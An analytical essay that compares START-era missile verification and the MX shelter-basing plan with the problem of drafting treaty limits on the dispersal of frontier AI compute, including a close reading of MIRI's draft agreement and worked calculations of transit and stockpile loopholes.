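American monitors had been at Votkinsk since 1988 under the earlier treaty, and began START monitoring there in January 1995. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which later ran the operation, kept no more than 30 people working there around the clock. DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)* reports that the monitors recorded the number of every SS-25 and of its successor, the SS-27. Unlike the earlier treaty, START did not let them X-ray the canisters. Russia built dozens of missiles during the 15 years of START monitoring, according to The Washington Times (2009), so the monitors had few to count.

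Monitoring ended at the other two plants on the treaty's list. In May 1995, the United States and Ukraine stopped it at Pavlograd, which had assembled the SS-24. Russia's right to monitor the American plant at Promontory, Utah, lapsed in April 2001, a year after the United States reported that it had stopped making the MX.

The treaty allowed each side 28 inspections a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. This matches the total of 15 data-update and suspect-site inspections, three inspections of formerly declared facilities, and ten to count the warheads on a missile. Baseline and post-exercise inspections were additional. *START expiration ends U.S. inspection of Russian nuclear bases* (Federal News Network, 2010) reports that Americans inspected Russian bases every few weeks. An inspection every two or three weeks would have used most of their quota.

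The two governments argued a good deal about the details. In its 2005 compliance report, the State Department complained that Russia had failed to account for some road-mobile missiles and had refused to let inspectors measure canisters (The Washington Times, 2010). It also said that the United States could not determine whether Russia was exceeding the warhead limits. By 2010, the two sides had settled their disputes over the movement of road-mobile missiles and the inspection of warheads (Atlantic Council, *Report finds Russians may not be in compliance*, 2010).

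The State Department's 2010 report found that Russia had kept within START's central limits for all 15 years. The Obama administration was then asking the Senate to approve New START, so it had a reason to present the old treaty as a success. But the 2005 report, from an administration much less supportive of arms control, had reached the same conclusion about the central limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says* (2010). This seems to conflict with the 2005 complaint about warheads. The explanation may be that the central limits used a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile, so Russia could meet them even if inspectors could not confirm how many warheads a particular missile carried.

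Some disputes remained unresolved when the treaty expired, and the two governments agreed to keep them confidential. The Moscow Times' *US Says START Spats Didn't Include Cheating* reported that Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department official responsible for verification, called them minor and technical. Outsiders could not check her description. Russia published a list of complaints about American compliance.

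### Why the monitors left Votkinsk

The American monitors left on 4 December 2009, a day before START expired. Republicans and Democrats blamed each other for the end of monitoring. In autumn 2008, the Bush administration had proposed a new treaty that did not include monitoring at Votkinsk. Paula DeSutter, its official in charge of verification, told The Washington Times that this treaty would have limited warheads but not missiles, so the United States would not have needed to count every missile Russia built. She said that President Obama, who did want to limit missiles, could have restored the monitoring. Obama's officials told Congress that they were stuck with the earlier deal. DeSutter's argument astonished Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, who criticised the Bush proposal in Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Votkinsk* (2009).

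Russia insisted on leaving the monitoring of missile plants out of the next treaty, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009). Experts told AFP (2009) that Moscow saw the old rules as asymmetrical and as concessions by a weak Soviet Union. The complaint about asymmetry had some basis. The United States was no longer building long-range missiles, and Russia had withdrawn its monitors from there in 2001, so for the treaty's last eight years only Russia had foreign monitors at a missile plant.

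New START replaced the factory monitors with a duty to report, within 48 hours, each missile that left a plant, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. It also cut the annual quota of inspections to 18. Critics in Congress feared that Russia could now deploy hundreds of uncounted missiles. In January 2023, the State Department declared Russia in violation of the treaty for refusing inspections, not for hiding missiles. That is only weak evidence against the critics, because the United States was less likely to notice hidden missiles without a count at the factory.

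### What made the count possible

Portal monitoring was practical because there were few factories to watch. START I let each side keep a list of up to 300 approved monitors. At 30 per plant, that was enough to staff at most ten plants without any rotation, and the United States never had to watch more than two. A secret plant would also have been hard to run because it would have needed large rocket motors, and the treaty let each side keep motors for mobile missiles only at declared locations.

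The missiles were also large and distinctive. An SS-25 in its canister was over 20 metres long, so monitors could ignore most of the traffic through the gates and check the rest with simple measuring equipment. Monitoring gates would be much less useful for counting AI chips, because chips fit in a suitcase.

The count also required a credible starting inventory, which was possible because the SS-25 was fairly new. Only the first few years of production had passed without monitoring at the factory gate. For missiles built in those years, the United States had to rely on Soviet declarations, its own satellites and the baseline inspections.

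## Proving a number while hiding locations: the MX shelter plans

Nearly a decade before American monitors arrived at Votkinsk, the Carter administration designed a missile force that the Soviet Union could count by satellite without learning where the missiles were. The plan, known as multiple protective shelters, would have hidden 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters. It never went ahead, but the design and the arguments over it show in detail how a state might prove the size of a force while hiding its location.

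### Twenty-three shelters for each missile

The design gave each missile its own cluster of 23 shelters. *The MX Weapon System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, describes each shelter as a horizontal concrete tube 52 metres long, buried under 1.5 metres of earth. Neighbouring shelters would stand about 1.8 km apart so that one warhead could not destroy two. A transporter 61 metres long, weighing over 700 tonnes when loaded, would carry the missile and its launcher between the shelters in the cluster.

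The Air Force wanted to scatter the clusters over about 124,000 square km of Nevada and Utah, almost exactly the largest deployment area that START I later allowed. Fences would close off only about 85 square km of that.

Crews also needed decoys, because a missile is heavy and gives off heat, noise and traces of fuel. *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, a CBO paper (Soule and Davison 1979), describes the deception planned for an earlier version with upright shelters. After leaving a missile in one shelter, a crew would pick up a set of metal rods of the same weight and drive to several others, lowering the rods into each and pulling them out again. The decoys would contain chemicals to confuse fuel sensors, along with heat and noise generators. Shelters without missiles would draw as much electricity as those with missiles and send signals at random times, as if reporting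 faults. Repair crews would visit them and behave exactly as they did at shelters with missiles. Soule and Davison allowed more than $900 million for such countermeasures.

If the deception worked, a missile would have to move only for repairs, a few times a year. GAO reported that if the Air Force suspected a leak, crews could change the positions of all 200 missiles in about nine hours.

### How many missiles would survive

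Suppose *M* missiles hide among *N* shelters, and an attacker fires *W* warheads, no more than one at each shelter. If each warhead has a chance *p* of arriving and destroying its shelter, the expected number of surviving missiles is

$$S = M\left(1 - \frac{pW}{N}\right)$$

Soule and Davison assumed that 85% of Soviet warheads would work and that 98% of those would destroy their shelters, so *p* is about 0.83. They started with a Soviet force of 5,928 warheads on multiple-warhead ICBMs, which assumed that SALT II's limits held and that the Soviets did not respond to the shelters. Two warheads for each of the 744 older American silos would leave 4,440 for the shelters. CBO's own design had 310 missiles and 5,500 shelters:

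$$310 \times \left(1 - \frac{0.833 \times 4{,}440}{5{,}500}\right) \approx 102$$

About 100 missiles carrying 1,000 warheads would therefore survive, at a cost of $34.7 billion in 1980 dollars. The administration's smaller plan would have kept more old silos in service, which the Soviets would also have had to target, leaving them about 4,220 warheads for the plan's 4,600 shelters. On the same assumptions, 47 of the 200 missiles would survive.

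A half-built system would have been nearly useless. Soule and Davison calculated that the first 2,500 shelters would save only about 150 American warheads, because the Soviets could fire at every shelter and still have warheads left. The number of surviving warheads rises steeply only once shelters outnumber the working Soviet warheads that could attack them.

The plan therefore depended on a treaty. The table below applies the same assumptions to the administration's 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters. If the Soviets have more warheads than there are shelters, they aim a second warhead at as many shelters as they can. The second warhead matters only if the first fails to arrive. The last column gives Soule and Davison's estimates of what the United States would have to spend on a system large enough to keep 1,000 warheads safe.

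| Soviet force | Warheads | Left for the shelters | MX missiles surviving, of 200 | Cost of 1,000 surviving warheads (billions of 1980 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut below SALT II's limits | 3,900 | 2,192 | 121 | 27 |
| Within SALT II, no response | 5,928 | 4,220 | 47 | 35 |
| Largest that SALT II allowed | 8,200 | 6,492 | 23 | 41 |
| More missiles | 9,100 | 7,392 | 18 | 45 |
| More warheads per missile | 15,000 | 13,292 | 8 or fewer | 48 |
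| More of both | 23,000 | 21,292 | 8 or fewer | 63 |

The most useful clause in SALT II was therefore its limit of ten warheads on any ICBM. Soule and Davison cite an estimate that the largest Soviet missile could have carried about 25 smaller warheads. But the treaty would have expired at the end of 1985, before the first shelter was ready, and it put almost no limit on stored missiles. If the Soviets could have launched 100 stored missiles with ten warheads each, the number of surviving warheads in CBO's design would have fallen from 1,000 to about 500. Doubling the number of shelters as insurance would have cost about $14 billion more.

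The Defense Department replied that the United States could keep up, since a new shelter would cost it no more than a new warhead would cost the Soviets. GAO pointed out that the Department had not examined whether it could obtain land for up to 4,600 more shelters, or raise construction from 1,150 a year to 2,000. The Air Force's Strategic Air Command projected that 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters might be too few even with the treaty in force. GAO put the cost of the plan to the year 2000 at about $34 billion in 1978 dollars, or $70 billion with expected inflation, and told Congress that nobody could yet predict the final size or price.

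Missile defence offered a cheaper way to keep up, because the defender would know which shelters to protect. In Soule and Davison's example, two missiles hide among 40 shelters and the Soviets have 20 perfect warheads, so one missile survives on average. If the Soviets double their warheads to 40, the United States can either build 40 more shelters or deploy two interceptors, each with a 50% chance of success, to defend only the two shelters that hold missiles. Either way, one missile survives on average. But the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned the mobile defences this would have required.

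### Counting before hiding

The Soviets were to count each missile before it was hidden in a cluster of shelters. Workers would put missiles and launchers together at a single assembly area, as openly as possible, so that satellites could photograph the work. A special vehicle would then carry each missile to its cluster along a dedicated road, which replaced the railway in the first plans. The lighter support roads could not take these vehicles. Soule and Davison call the arrangement a "choke point" and expected the journey to take several days, long enough for a satellite to notice.

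Decoys could have made the missile count unreliable if they had followed the same route as the missiles. In the version Soule and Davison describe, workers would build the decoys and transporters inside the deployment area, so that only real missiles passed the choke point. Near the shelters, the Air Force would not put up any building large enough to assemble missiles in secret.

Two further features would have revealed missiles added later. A barrier would separate each cluster from the dedicated road, and removing it to let a missile through would leave marks that satellites could see. Each shelter would also have two ports in its roof, which crews would dig out and open at least once a year so that satellites could look in. The decoys therefore had to match a missile to every sensor when the ports were closed but look different from above when the ports were open. Crews could reshuffle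 the cluster afterwards, making the photographs useless for aiming. The designers laid the shelters on their sides partly because of concern that satellites could not see to the bottom of an upright one.

The Air Force estimated that these extra features would cost about $1 billion. GAO thought the controlled assembly and the road should be enough to prevent secret additions, and said the ports in particular seemed unnecessary. The Defense Department wanted them partly as a precedent, because it expected to have to count the missiles in a Soviet version one day. That is a fair answer to GAO, because Congress and the press would have made it hard for the Air Force to add missiles secretly, but the United States could not rely on either to expose a Soviet deception.

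### What a leak would have cost

GAO called secrecy about the missiles' locations an absolute requirement. But anyone could have walked, driven or prospected for minerals outside the fences, and existing law might not have let guards seize a hidden sensor or restrain a suspected spy. The Air Force considered asking Congress to make the use of such sensors a felony. It also considered acquiring rights to search strips of land beside the roads and around the shelters. GAO complained that Congress was being asked for the land before anyone had settled how far these powers would restrict the public.

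A partial leak would have done disproportionate damage, because finding a missile also reveals 22 empty shelters that the attacker can skip. Suppose the Soviets have 4,220 warheads for the shelters and learn where half of the 200 missiles are. They send two warheads to each of those 100 missiles, leaving 4,020 for the 2,300 shelters that hide the other 100. That is enough to hit every one of those shelters once and three-quarters of them twice. About 12 of the 200 missiles survive, compared with 47 if no locations leak.

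Soule and Davison warned that the danger of detection could never disappear, and that if the Soviets found a way to locate the missiles, the United States might have little or no warning of it before a war. The Air Force planned a permanent programme, modelled on one the Navy ran for its submarines, to invent detection methods and defeat them. The missiles' communications could also have revealed their locations. *Command, Control, and Communications (C3)* examines this problem and concludes that acceptable technical solutions were available with enough money and effort.

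### The treaty dispute and the Soviet copy

The Office of Technology Assessment, another congressional agency, compared the alternatives in *MX Missile Basing* (September 1981). It found five feasible ways to base the missile, all with serious risks, high costs or other important drawbacks. None was likely to make the MX survivable much before 1990. The report's chapter *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options* explains why shelters raised harder problems for arms control than submarines, aircraft or silos did.

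Article IV of SALT II banned new fixed ICBM launchers, and the Soviet Union maintained that the MX shelters were fixed launchers. The United States answered that a shelter could not launch anything without the mobile launcher inside it, so only the mobile launchers counted.

The American case was stronger for some designs than for others. Soule and Davison report that Paul Nitze, the former SALT negotiator, told Congress in 1979 that the Soviets reportedly objected to upright shelters but might accept horizontal ones used with a vehicle that carried, raised and fired the missile. In April 1980 the Defense Department replaced that vehicle with a separate transporter and launcher. GAO notes that the shelter, which had played no part in the launch under the previous design, would now physically support it. The Department still had an argument, since the launcher held the firing equipment, but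 it had dropped the one arrangement the Soviets had reportedly been willing to consider.

Critics worried more about what would happen if the Soviet Union built shelters too. A state with 200 missiles in 4,600 shelters has 4,400 empty shelters, already connected to roads, power and command posts. It could openly renounce the treaty and fill them with stored missiles, or secretly add a few missiles at a time. The Office of Technology Assessment warned in its chapter that adequately verifying a violation might become impossible.

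Soule and Davison answered that any mobile missile posed this problem, and that the Soviets might build mobile missiles whatever the United States did. If they did, an American system with a choke point would put pressure on them to make their own missiles countable. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, had said that the United States would insist that they do so. Soule and Davison conceded that a choke point could not reveal launchers hidden in warehouses elsewhere. They thought the best remedy would be to regulate production in a way the other side could check, but doubted that the Soviets would agree. In 1987 the Soviets agreed to monitors at the Votkinsk missile plant, so the proposal was more feasible than it had seemed in 1979.

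The shelters would also have weakened the American position in negotiations. Because their value depended so heavily on the number of Soviet warheads, Soviet negotiators could have demanded concessions elsewhere in return for a cap. The United States would also have been asking the Soviets to stop adding warheads while it kept building shelters, and they would have been reluctant to stop before it did. Soule and Davison considered a Soviet build-up in response to the shelters speculative, since the Soviets might want more warheads in any case. They also noted that deep cuts would make the shelters work better, which gave the United States a reason to seek such cuts.

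The Office of Technology Assessment's chapter did describe one benefit of shelters that worked: they would have given both sides less reason to strike first. The small mobile missiles that the Scowcroft Commission later recommended would have had the same effect.

### The proposals that followed

President Reagan supported the missile when he took office but had doubts about the shelters. The Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment* recounts that in March 1981 his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, appointed a panel under the physicist Charles Townes to review the options. Opposition was strong in Nevada and Utah, and in May the leaders of the Mormon Church came out against the plan. Reagan cancelled the shelters in October. His administration argued that the Soviets could build warheads to attack the shelters at least as fast as the United States could build them.

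The Reagan administration first proposed putting the initial missiles in strengthened silos while it studied missile defence, aircraft on constant patrol and deep tunnels. In November 1982 it instead chose a plan nicknamed "Dense Pack", which abandoned hiding altogether. A hundred missiles would stand in a hundred extremely hard silos about 550 metres apart near Cheyenne, Wyoming. In theory, the first Soviet warheads to explode would destroy or deflect those arriving behind them, and enough missiles would survive to retaliate. Nobody could test this because the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The next month, Congress refused to pay for producing the missiles.

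The Scowcroft Commission then recommended putting the MX in existing silos. Congress accepted this, but in 1985 it limited the deployment to 50 missiles until the administration found a more survivable way to base them. Nearly a decade earlier, Congress had cut off money for putting the MX in fixed silos because it doubted they would survive, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Insuring Survivability*.

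The last proposal, rail garrison, would have kept the 50 missiles on 25 trains at Air Force bases. On warning of an attack, the trains would have moved onto the national railway network. This plan avoided the land dispute, and if the trains left in time, they would have had far more possible locations than the 4,600 shelters provided. Art Hobson, a physicist, judged that a single missile submarine attacking at short notice could destroy such a force in its garrisons. President George H. W. Bush cancelled the trains in 1991, as the Cold War ended.

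### Copying the plan with AI chips

A state could use the same method to prove how much frontier compute it has without showing which sites matter. Inspectors would count chips before they reached their data centres, and the state would declare the national total in H100-equivalents but keep the distribution secret. A limit on capability depends on the total, so if two states agree on a ceiling of five million H100-equivalents each, neither needs to know which of the other's buildings is training the newest model.

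Empty buildings would make poor decoys, however. Hiding one working 25 MW site among 23, as the MX plan would have hidden each missile among 23 shelters, would take 22 data centres that were fully fitted except for chips. At about $350 million each, these decoys would cost $7.7 billion, while the site they concealed would be worth $1.1 billion. Satellites can detect heat, so the decoys would also have to use about 550 MW in total, the output of a large power station, to pass for working sites.

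Real data centres are much better cover. A company with 23 working sites can train its most important model at one of them and serve ordinary customers from the rest. This deception would cost little because the decoys earn money. All 23 sites contain chips and give off heat. The company could even let inspectors count the chips at every site, provided they did not learn what the chips were computing. If it suspected a leak, it could copy the model to another site over fibre, without sending a truck.

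A rival could still afford to attack all 23 sites, because cruise missiles are cheap next to data centres and no treaty limits them the way SALT II would have limited warheads. But it might hold back because the attack would also damage 22 data centres that hospitals, banks and other customers were using.

A dispersal limit meant to keep AI projects exposed to a rival's threats would fail under these conditions. The rival would know the total and perhaps every address, but could not threaten the project that worried it without threatening all the others. To keep projects exposed, negotiators would have to demand current information on the work done at each site, which an AI equivalent of the MX plan would withhold. The same secrecy would defeat a limit meant to let monitors see what the chips were doing.

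Even a limit on total capability would have the same problem as the empty shelters, because undeclared chips could use the spare power and cooling that owners keep for ordinary growth. The MX designers could control what entered a cluster because a missile needed a special vehicle and road, but chips can arrive in a delivery van. A checkpoint on the way to the data centre would therefore miss them unless the count began at the factories that make them.

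## Writing a dispersal limit for frontier compute

A limit on compute dispersal must specify what unit it counts, when the count starts, which sites owners must declare, how many chips may be outside those sites, what notice a move requires, and what happens in an emergency. The missile treaties contain a rule on each point. With small changes, some of those rules would work for chips, but START I's allowance for missiles on the move would let a state train a powerful model before anyone noticed the chips were missing.

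Few people have written treaty language to limit the dispersal of frontier compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation, and notes that they depend on tools that are not ready, such as trustworthy meters built into the chips.

### MIRI's draft

The closest existing text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which MIRI published in November 2025. The proposed agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a company could not legally repeat that run. Companies could keep using older models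 but give them no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

Article V of the draft supports the ban by restricting where chips can be kept. Owners would have to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared site open to monitors. Chips form one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work on the same job. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit if they were in one building.

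The number 16 fits the training thresholds. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, and Scher and colleagues assume that training uses half of that. Sixteen chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in

$$\frac{10^{22}}{16 \times 0.5 \times 1.98 \times 10^{15}} \approx 631{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 7.3\ \text{days}$$

The owner of an undeclared cluster could train a small model in a week but would need 100 times as long, or two years, to reach 10^24 and train a banned one.

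The limit of sixteen chips, a tiny cluster by commercial standards, is set so low partly because training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a limit offering the same protection would fall to about five chips after one year and to less than one chip after three. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Missile negotiators didn't have this problem, because an SS-25 carried one warhead in 1991 and still carried one when START I expired. To slow these improvements, the MIRI draft also restricts research into more efficient training. It lets the head of the agreement's technical body change the thresholds immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve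 it.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a second limit of 1,280 GB of high-speed memory, the amount on 16 H100s, to make it harder to train one model across many small clusters. The 80 GB version of NVIDIA's older A100 chip has as much memory as an H100 but about a third of the speed, so the original definition allowed 50 of them in an undeclared cluster. The memory limit reduces that to 16.

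### What to count

SALT I limited launchers, and both sides put more warheads on their missiles. START I instead counted each missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads. A compute limit can similarly count each chip of a given type as a fixed number of H100-equivalents.

That number has to reflect what the hardware could do, regardless of its current use. START I's drafters faced this problem with new missiles, because a side could test one with a single warhead and add more later. Article III(4) of the treaty text from the US Department of State therefore set a minimum warhead count for most new types. The minimum was 40% of the weight the missile could throw, divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it and rounded down. A missile that could throw 4,200 kg and had a 200 kg warhead would have counted as at least eight warheads, even if its owner had only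 tested it with one.

With chips, the weak point is numerical precision, because most chips run faster with shorter numbers. The MIRI draft defines an H100-equivalent mainly by 16-bit speed, whereas Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed. A new chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits but runs twice as fast at 8 bits would count as one H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed and two by 8-bit speed. A treaty should rate each chip at whichever precision gives the higher count. Otherwise, chipmakers will design chips whose extra speed comes at the precision the treaty doesn't measure.

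START I also made it hard for a side to claim a reduction it could easily reverse. A side could lower the number of warheads counted on some existing missiles, but if it removed more than two per missile, it had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a new one. By the same reasoning, a chip that its owner has slowed with software should count at full speed.

### When to start counting

The first declarations under START I described each side's forces as of 1 September 1990, eleven months before the treaty was signed. After that date, a missile entered the count when it first left the factory, and a submarine's launchers did so when the submarine first went into the water.

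The MIRI draft gives each state 120 days after the agreement takes effect to move its clusters into declared sites and list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips. The state must then update the list at least every 90 days. The draft has no earlier reference date. Barnett, who also worked on the draft, warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips so they could keep some unmonitored.

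A drafter can reduce that risk by choosing a reference date before serious talks begin and collecting chipmakers' delivery records from then on. Suppose a state had 1.7 million H100-equivalents on the reference date and received 400,000 more before its first list was due. If it lists 2 million and has destroyed none, 100,000 are missing from the list. Without the reference date and the delivery records, the list would look complete.

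Delivery records leave out smuggled chips. A Chinese company that had obtained chips in breach of American export controls would incriminate itself and its suppliers by listing them. The United States would probably have to promise not to prosecute if it wanted a complete list.

Scher and colleagues suggest that states could consolidate in stages, starting with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and continuing with those above 10,000 over the next 30 days. This would give inspectors time to prepare, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it might also give states more opportunities to hide chips. In SALT I, both sides agreed to observe the freeze from the day they signed. A compute agreement could partly address the risk of hidden chips by likewise forbidding unreported moves from the day of signature, while still collecting the declarations in stages. The moves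 might take longer than 120 days, because some receiving sites would have to add power and cooling first.

### Which sites to declare

Under the MIRI draft, companies keep their large data centres where they are. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. MIRI's *Summary* compares 16 H100-equivalents to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, so the rule would affect some universities as well as companies.

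The MIRI draft pushes owners to concentrate their chips, whereas START I's restricted areas made a large force spread out. The draft doesn't set a number of sites, but states may not keep chips in so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and the technical body can order them to consolidate further. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

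States would argue more about the word "infeasible" than about a number. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. If chip inspectors could cover 700 data centres, each would have to hold an average of about 63,000 of the world's roughly 44 million H100-equivalents. Such a site would draw 50 to 90 MW, depending on the age of its chips. The 20 to 30 MW facilities that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for in September 2026 would fall well below that range. Inspectors may not be able to cover even 700 sites, because the draft requires continuous monitoring at each one.

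Military data centres are a harder case. Barnett expects that some states may refuse to let anyone track the chips in them. The MIRI draft offers such sites more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. Military owners would still worry about consolidation because, as the draft's notes point out, it makes chips easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement.

A clause that covered only fixed buildings would miss data centres in shipping containers, much as SALT I missed mobile missiles. START I avoided that mistake in Article V(3), which allowed ICBMs only in silos, on road vehicles and on trains. Article V(18) also banned long-range ballistic missiles on surface ships, missile launchers on the seabed and nuclear weapons in orbit.

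A compute limit could likewise permit large clusters only in fixed buildings and in containers that each belong to one declared site. A container would count in full, and its owner would follow the same rules for moving it as for any other shipment of chips. A container holding just one GB200 NVL72, NVIDIA's cabinet-sized server with 72 chips, would exceed the MIRI limit many times over. The clause could ban clusters on ships and satellites, since inspectors could not reliably reach them.

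### Chips in other countries

Article V(28) of START I barred each side from basing its strategic weapons outside its own territory, even in an allied country. AI companies, by contrast, run a great deal of compute abroad, and the American government encourages some of it.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access to American chips. BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round export restrictions, and restated the American commitment to spreading its technology worldwide. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Exporters also need a licence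 to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the recipient is a qualifying company with an American headquarters or parent.

A ban copied from Article V(28) would force American cloud companies to bring their chips home and would leave host countries with empty buildings. A less drastic clause would record each chip under two countries. The host country would declare the site and admit inspectors, while the chip would count towards the total of the country where the company using it has its headquarters. If a Chinese company rented 50,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia, Malaysia would declare the site and admit inspectors, and China's total would rise by 50,000. Companies already have to keep the necessary records because the BIS rule depends on headquarters and ultimate parents. However, customers can rent chips by the hour, so the count would have to use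 an average over several months.

The ban still makes sense for countries outside the agreement, where inspectors would have no right of entry. The MIRI draft would normally bar sales of AI chips to those countries. A drafter could add that no company from a member state may run a large cluster there.

### How much may stay elsewhere

START I capped each side's spare missiles for mobile launchers at 250. The MIRI draft sets no comparable cap on the total number of chips outside declared sites. Anyone may keep a cluster of up to 16 H100-equivalents, provided that they do not link it to other clusters or rotate chips between sites to avoid monitoring. A country with 10,000 clusters of 16 would have 160,000 unmonitored H100-equivalents. Barnett argues that the absolute number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the total, because the number determines whether someone could use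 them for a large training run.

A national cap on undeclared chips would help less than it seems. In two years, 16 H100s can do about 11,700 days of single-chip work, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP. To keep a state's undeclared chips from doing that much in the 90 days between lists, the cap would have to be about 130 chips for the whole country. A country with universities and small companies could hardly comply. A realistic cap, such as 1% of the national total, would have to rely on the difficulty of secretly making thousands of small clusters work together. It would also require owners to register every chip they bought, whereas Scher and colleagues ask states only for reasonable efforts to monitor sales.

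### Chips on the move

START I allowed 15% of road-mobile launchers to be relocating at once, for up to 25 days. Suppose a state with 2 million H100-equivalents copies that allowance. It may then have 300,000 chips in transit. If it secretly assembles them on the first day and runs them throughout, at 990 trillion operations a second each, they can perform at most about

$$300{,}000 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 25 \times 86{,}400 \approx 6.4 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

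This is 640 times the MIRI draft's limit, which the chips would pass within the first hour. The calculation uses the training speed that Scher and colleagues assume, but a state would lose some of the 25 days to unpacking and repacking. To run 300,000 H100s, it would also need a hidden building with about 420 MW of power, a third of what Colossus 2 uses.

Neither obstacle makes the allowance safe. Even ten days of training would total 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The state could also divert a small part of the shipment. Ten thousand H100s need only 14 MW, and in 25 days they could perform about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 21 times the limit. The next batch could leave as soon as the previous one arrived.

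The same allowance was safe for missiles because a missile produces nothing in transit. An SS-25 that vanished for 25 days before reaching its new base was still one missile with one warhead, and an inspector could confirm that by reading its serial number. Missing chips can be used to train a new model, and their serial numbers will still match the list when they arrive. Barnett notes that the files of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and that a state might be unable to prove it had deleted every copy.

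A safer allowance would start from the amount of computing a state could do unseen and work back to the number of chips.

| Allowance for a state with 2 million H100-equivalents | Chips in transit | Days | Chip-days | FLOP if run throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I's 15% for 25 days | 300,000 | 25 | 7,500,000 | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| 15% for three days | 300,000 | 3 | 900,000 | 7.7 × 10^25 |
| 1% for three days | 20,000 | 3 | 60,000 | 5.1 × 10^24 |
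| 0.19% for three days | 3,800 | 3 | 11,400 | 9.8 × 10^23 |

Only the last row stays below 10^24 FLOP, and only for one shipment. A state could use several shipments in turn for the same training run. If chips last five years, this state has to bring in 400,000 new ones every year. At two days each, they would spend 800,000 chip-days in transit, which is 68 times the number needed to reach the limit. The state can replace its chips safely only if they cannot run in transit.

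START I applied a similar idea to rocket motors. Under Article IV(10), first-stage motors for mobile missiles could have their nozzles attached only at missile factories and motor test sites, so a motor on its way to a factory was not ready for use. An AI chip comes in one package with its memory, which makes it hard to remove a vital part, but inspectors could seal the crates. The IAEA already has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities. A clause for compute could combine seals with strict limits:

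- Chips travel switched off and under seal, from a monitored factory to a declared site or from one declared site to another.
- A shipment contains at most 3,800 H100-equivalents and takes at most three days.
- If a shipment arrives late or with a broken seal, inspectors count all its chips as having run since departure.
- A state that accumulates 11,700 chip-days in this way within a year must stop all transfers until inspectors have established what the chips were doing.

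The state in the example would need about 105 shipments a year for its 400,000 new chips, or about two a week. The small size of each shipment would provide most of the protection, because a broken seal might reveal a diversion only after the training was over. If the treaty allowed training runs of up to 10^26 FLOP, all these limits could be 100 times looser, but START I's allowance would still be more than six times too large.

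START I required a day's notice before a relocation but no permission. The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice and approval from the technical body, and allows inspectors to watch the transfer. The United States and China can each veto that body's decisions, so either could apparently stop the other from moving chips between its own buildings, although the draft presumes approval for transfers within and between member states. A drafter could go further and make approval automatic for any shipment that met the conditions above.

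### Replacing old chips

START I's rules for scrapping missiles depended on how easily a side could have hidden them. Under Article VII, a side could remove a silo-based missile from the count by making it inoperable in any way it chose, but it had to destroy mobile missiles by agreed procedures.

Chips are easier to hide than either kind of missile, so the MIRI draft is suitably strict. Under the draft, broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction, and owners may not sell the parts without permission. The same rule should apply to the spares a data centre keeps for repairs.

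If the agreement also limits total capacity, owners should exchange chips by capacity rather than one for one. An owner replacing 100,000 H100s with chips worth 2.3 H100-equivalents each could install about 43,500 new chips and would have to destroy all the H100s. Destroying them on site would avoid another shipment. The clause would also have to allow both sets of chips in the building for a few weeks, or the owner would have to shut down during the change. Monitors could check that the old chips stayed switched off once the new ones were running.

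The MIRI draft would also let the United States and China limit worldwide production of AI chips to replacements and modest growth. This would make it harder for a state to stockpile chips in case the agreement collapsed.

### Emergencies

In an emergency, START I let each side scatter all its forces for as long as it liked and shut out inspectors in the meantime. The MIRI draft keeps inspections going, but its emergency rule is also loose. An owner may move chips for safety or security reasons without advance notice and report the move "as soon as practicable", after which the technical body verifies it. The draft does not limit how many chips may move or for how long. If a state moved 50,000 H100-equivalents and inspectors reached them ten days later, the chips could have done 500,000 chip-days of work, 43 times what the limit allows.

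Most data centre operators don't need to disperse their chips the way militaries disperse mobile missiles. If a flood or power failure shuts down a data centre, its operator can move the work to another site over fibre without moving the chips.

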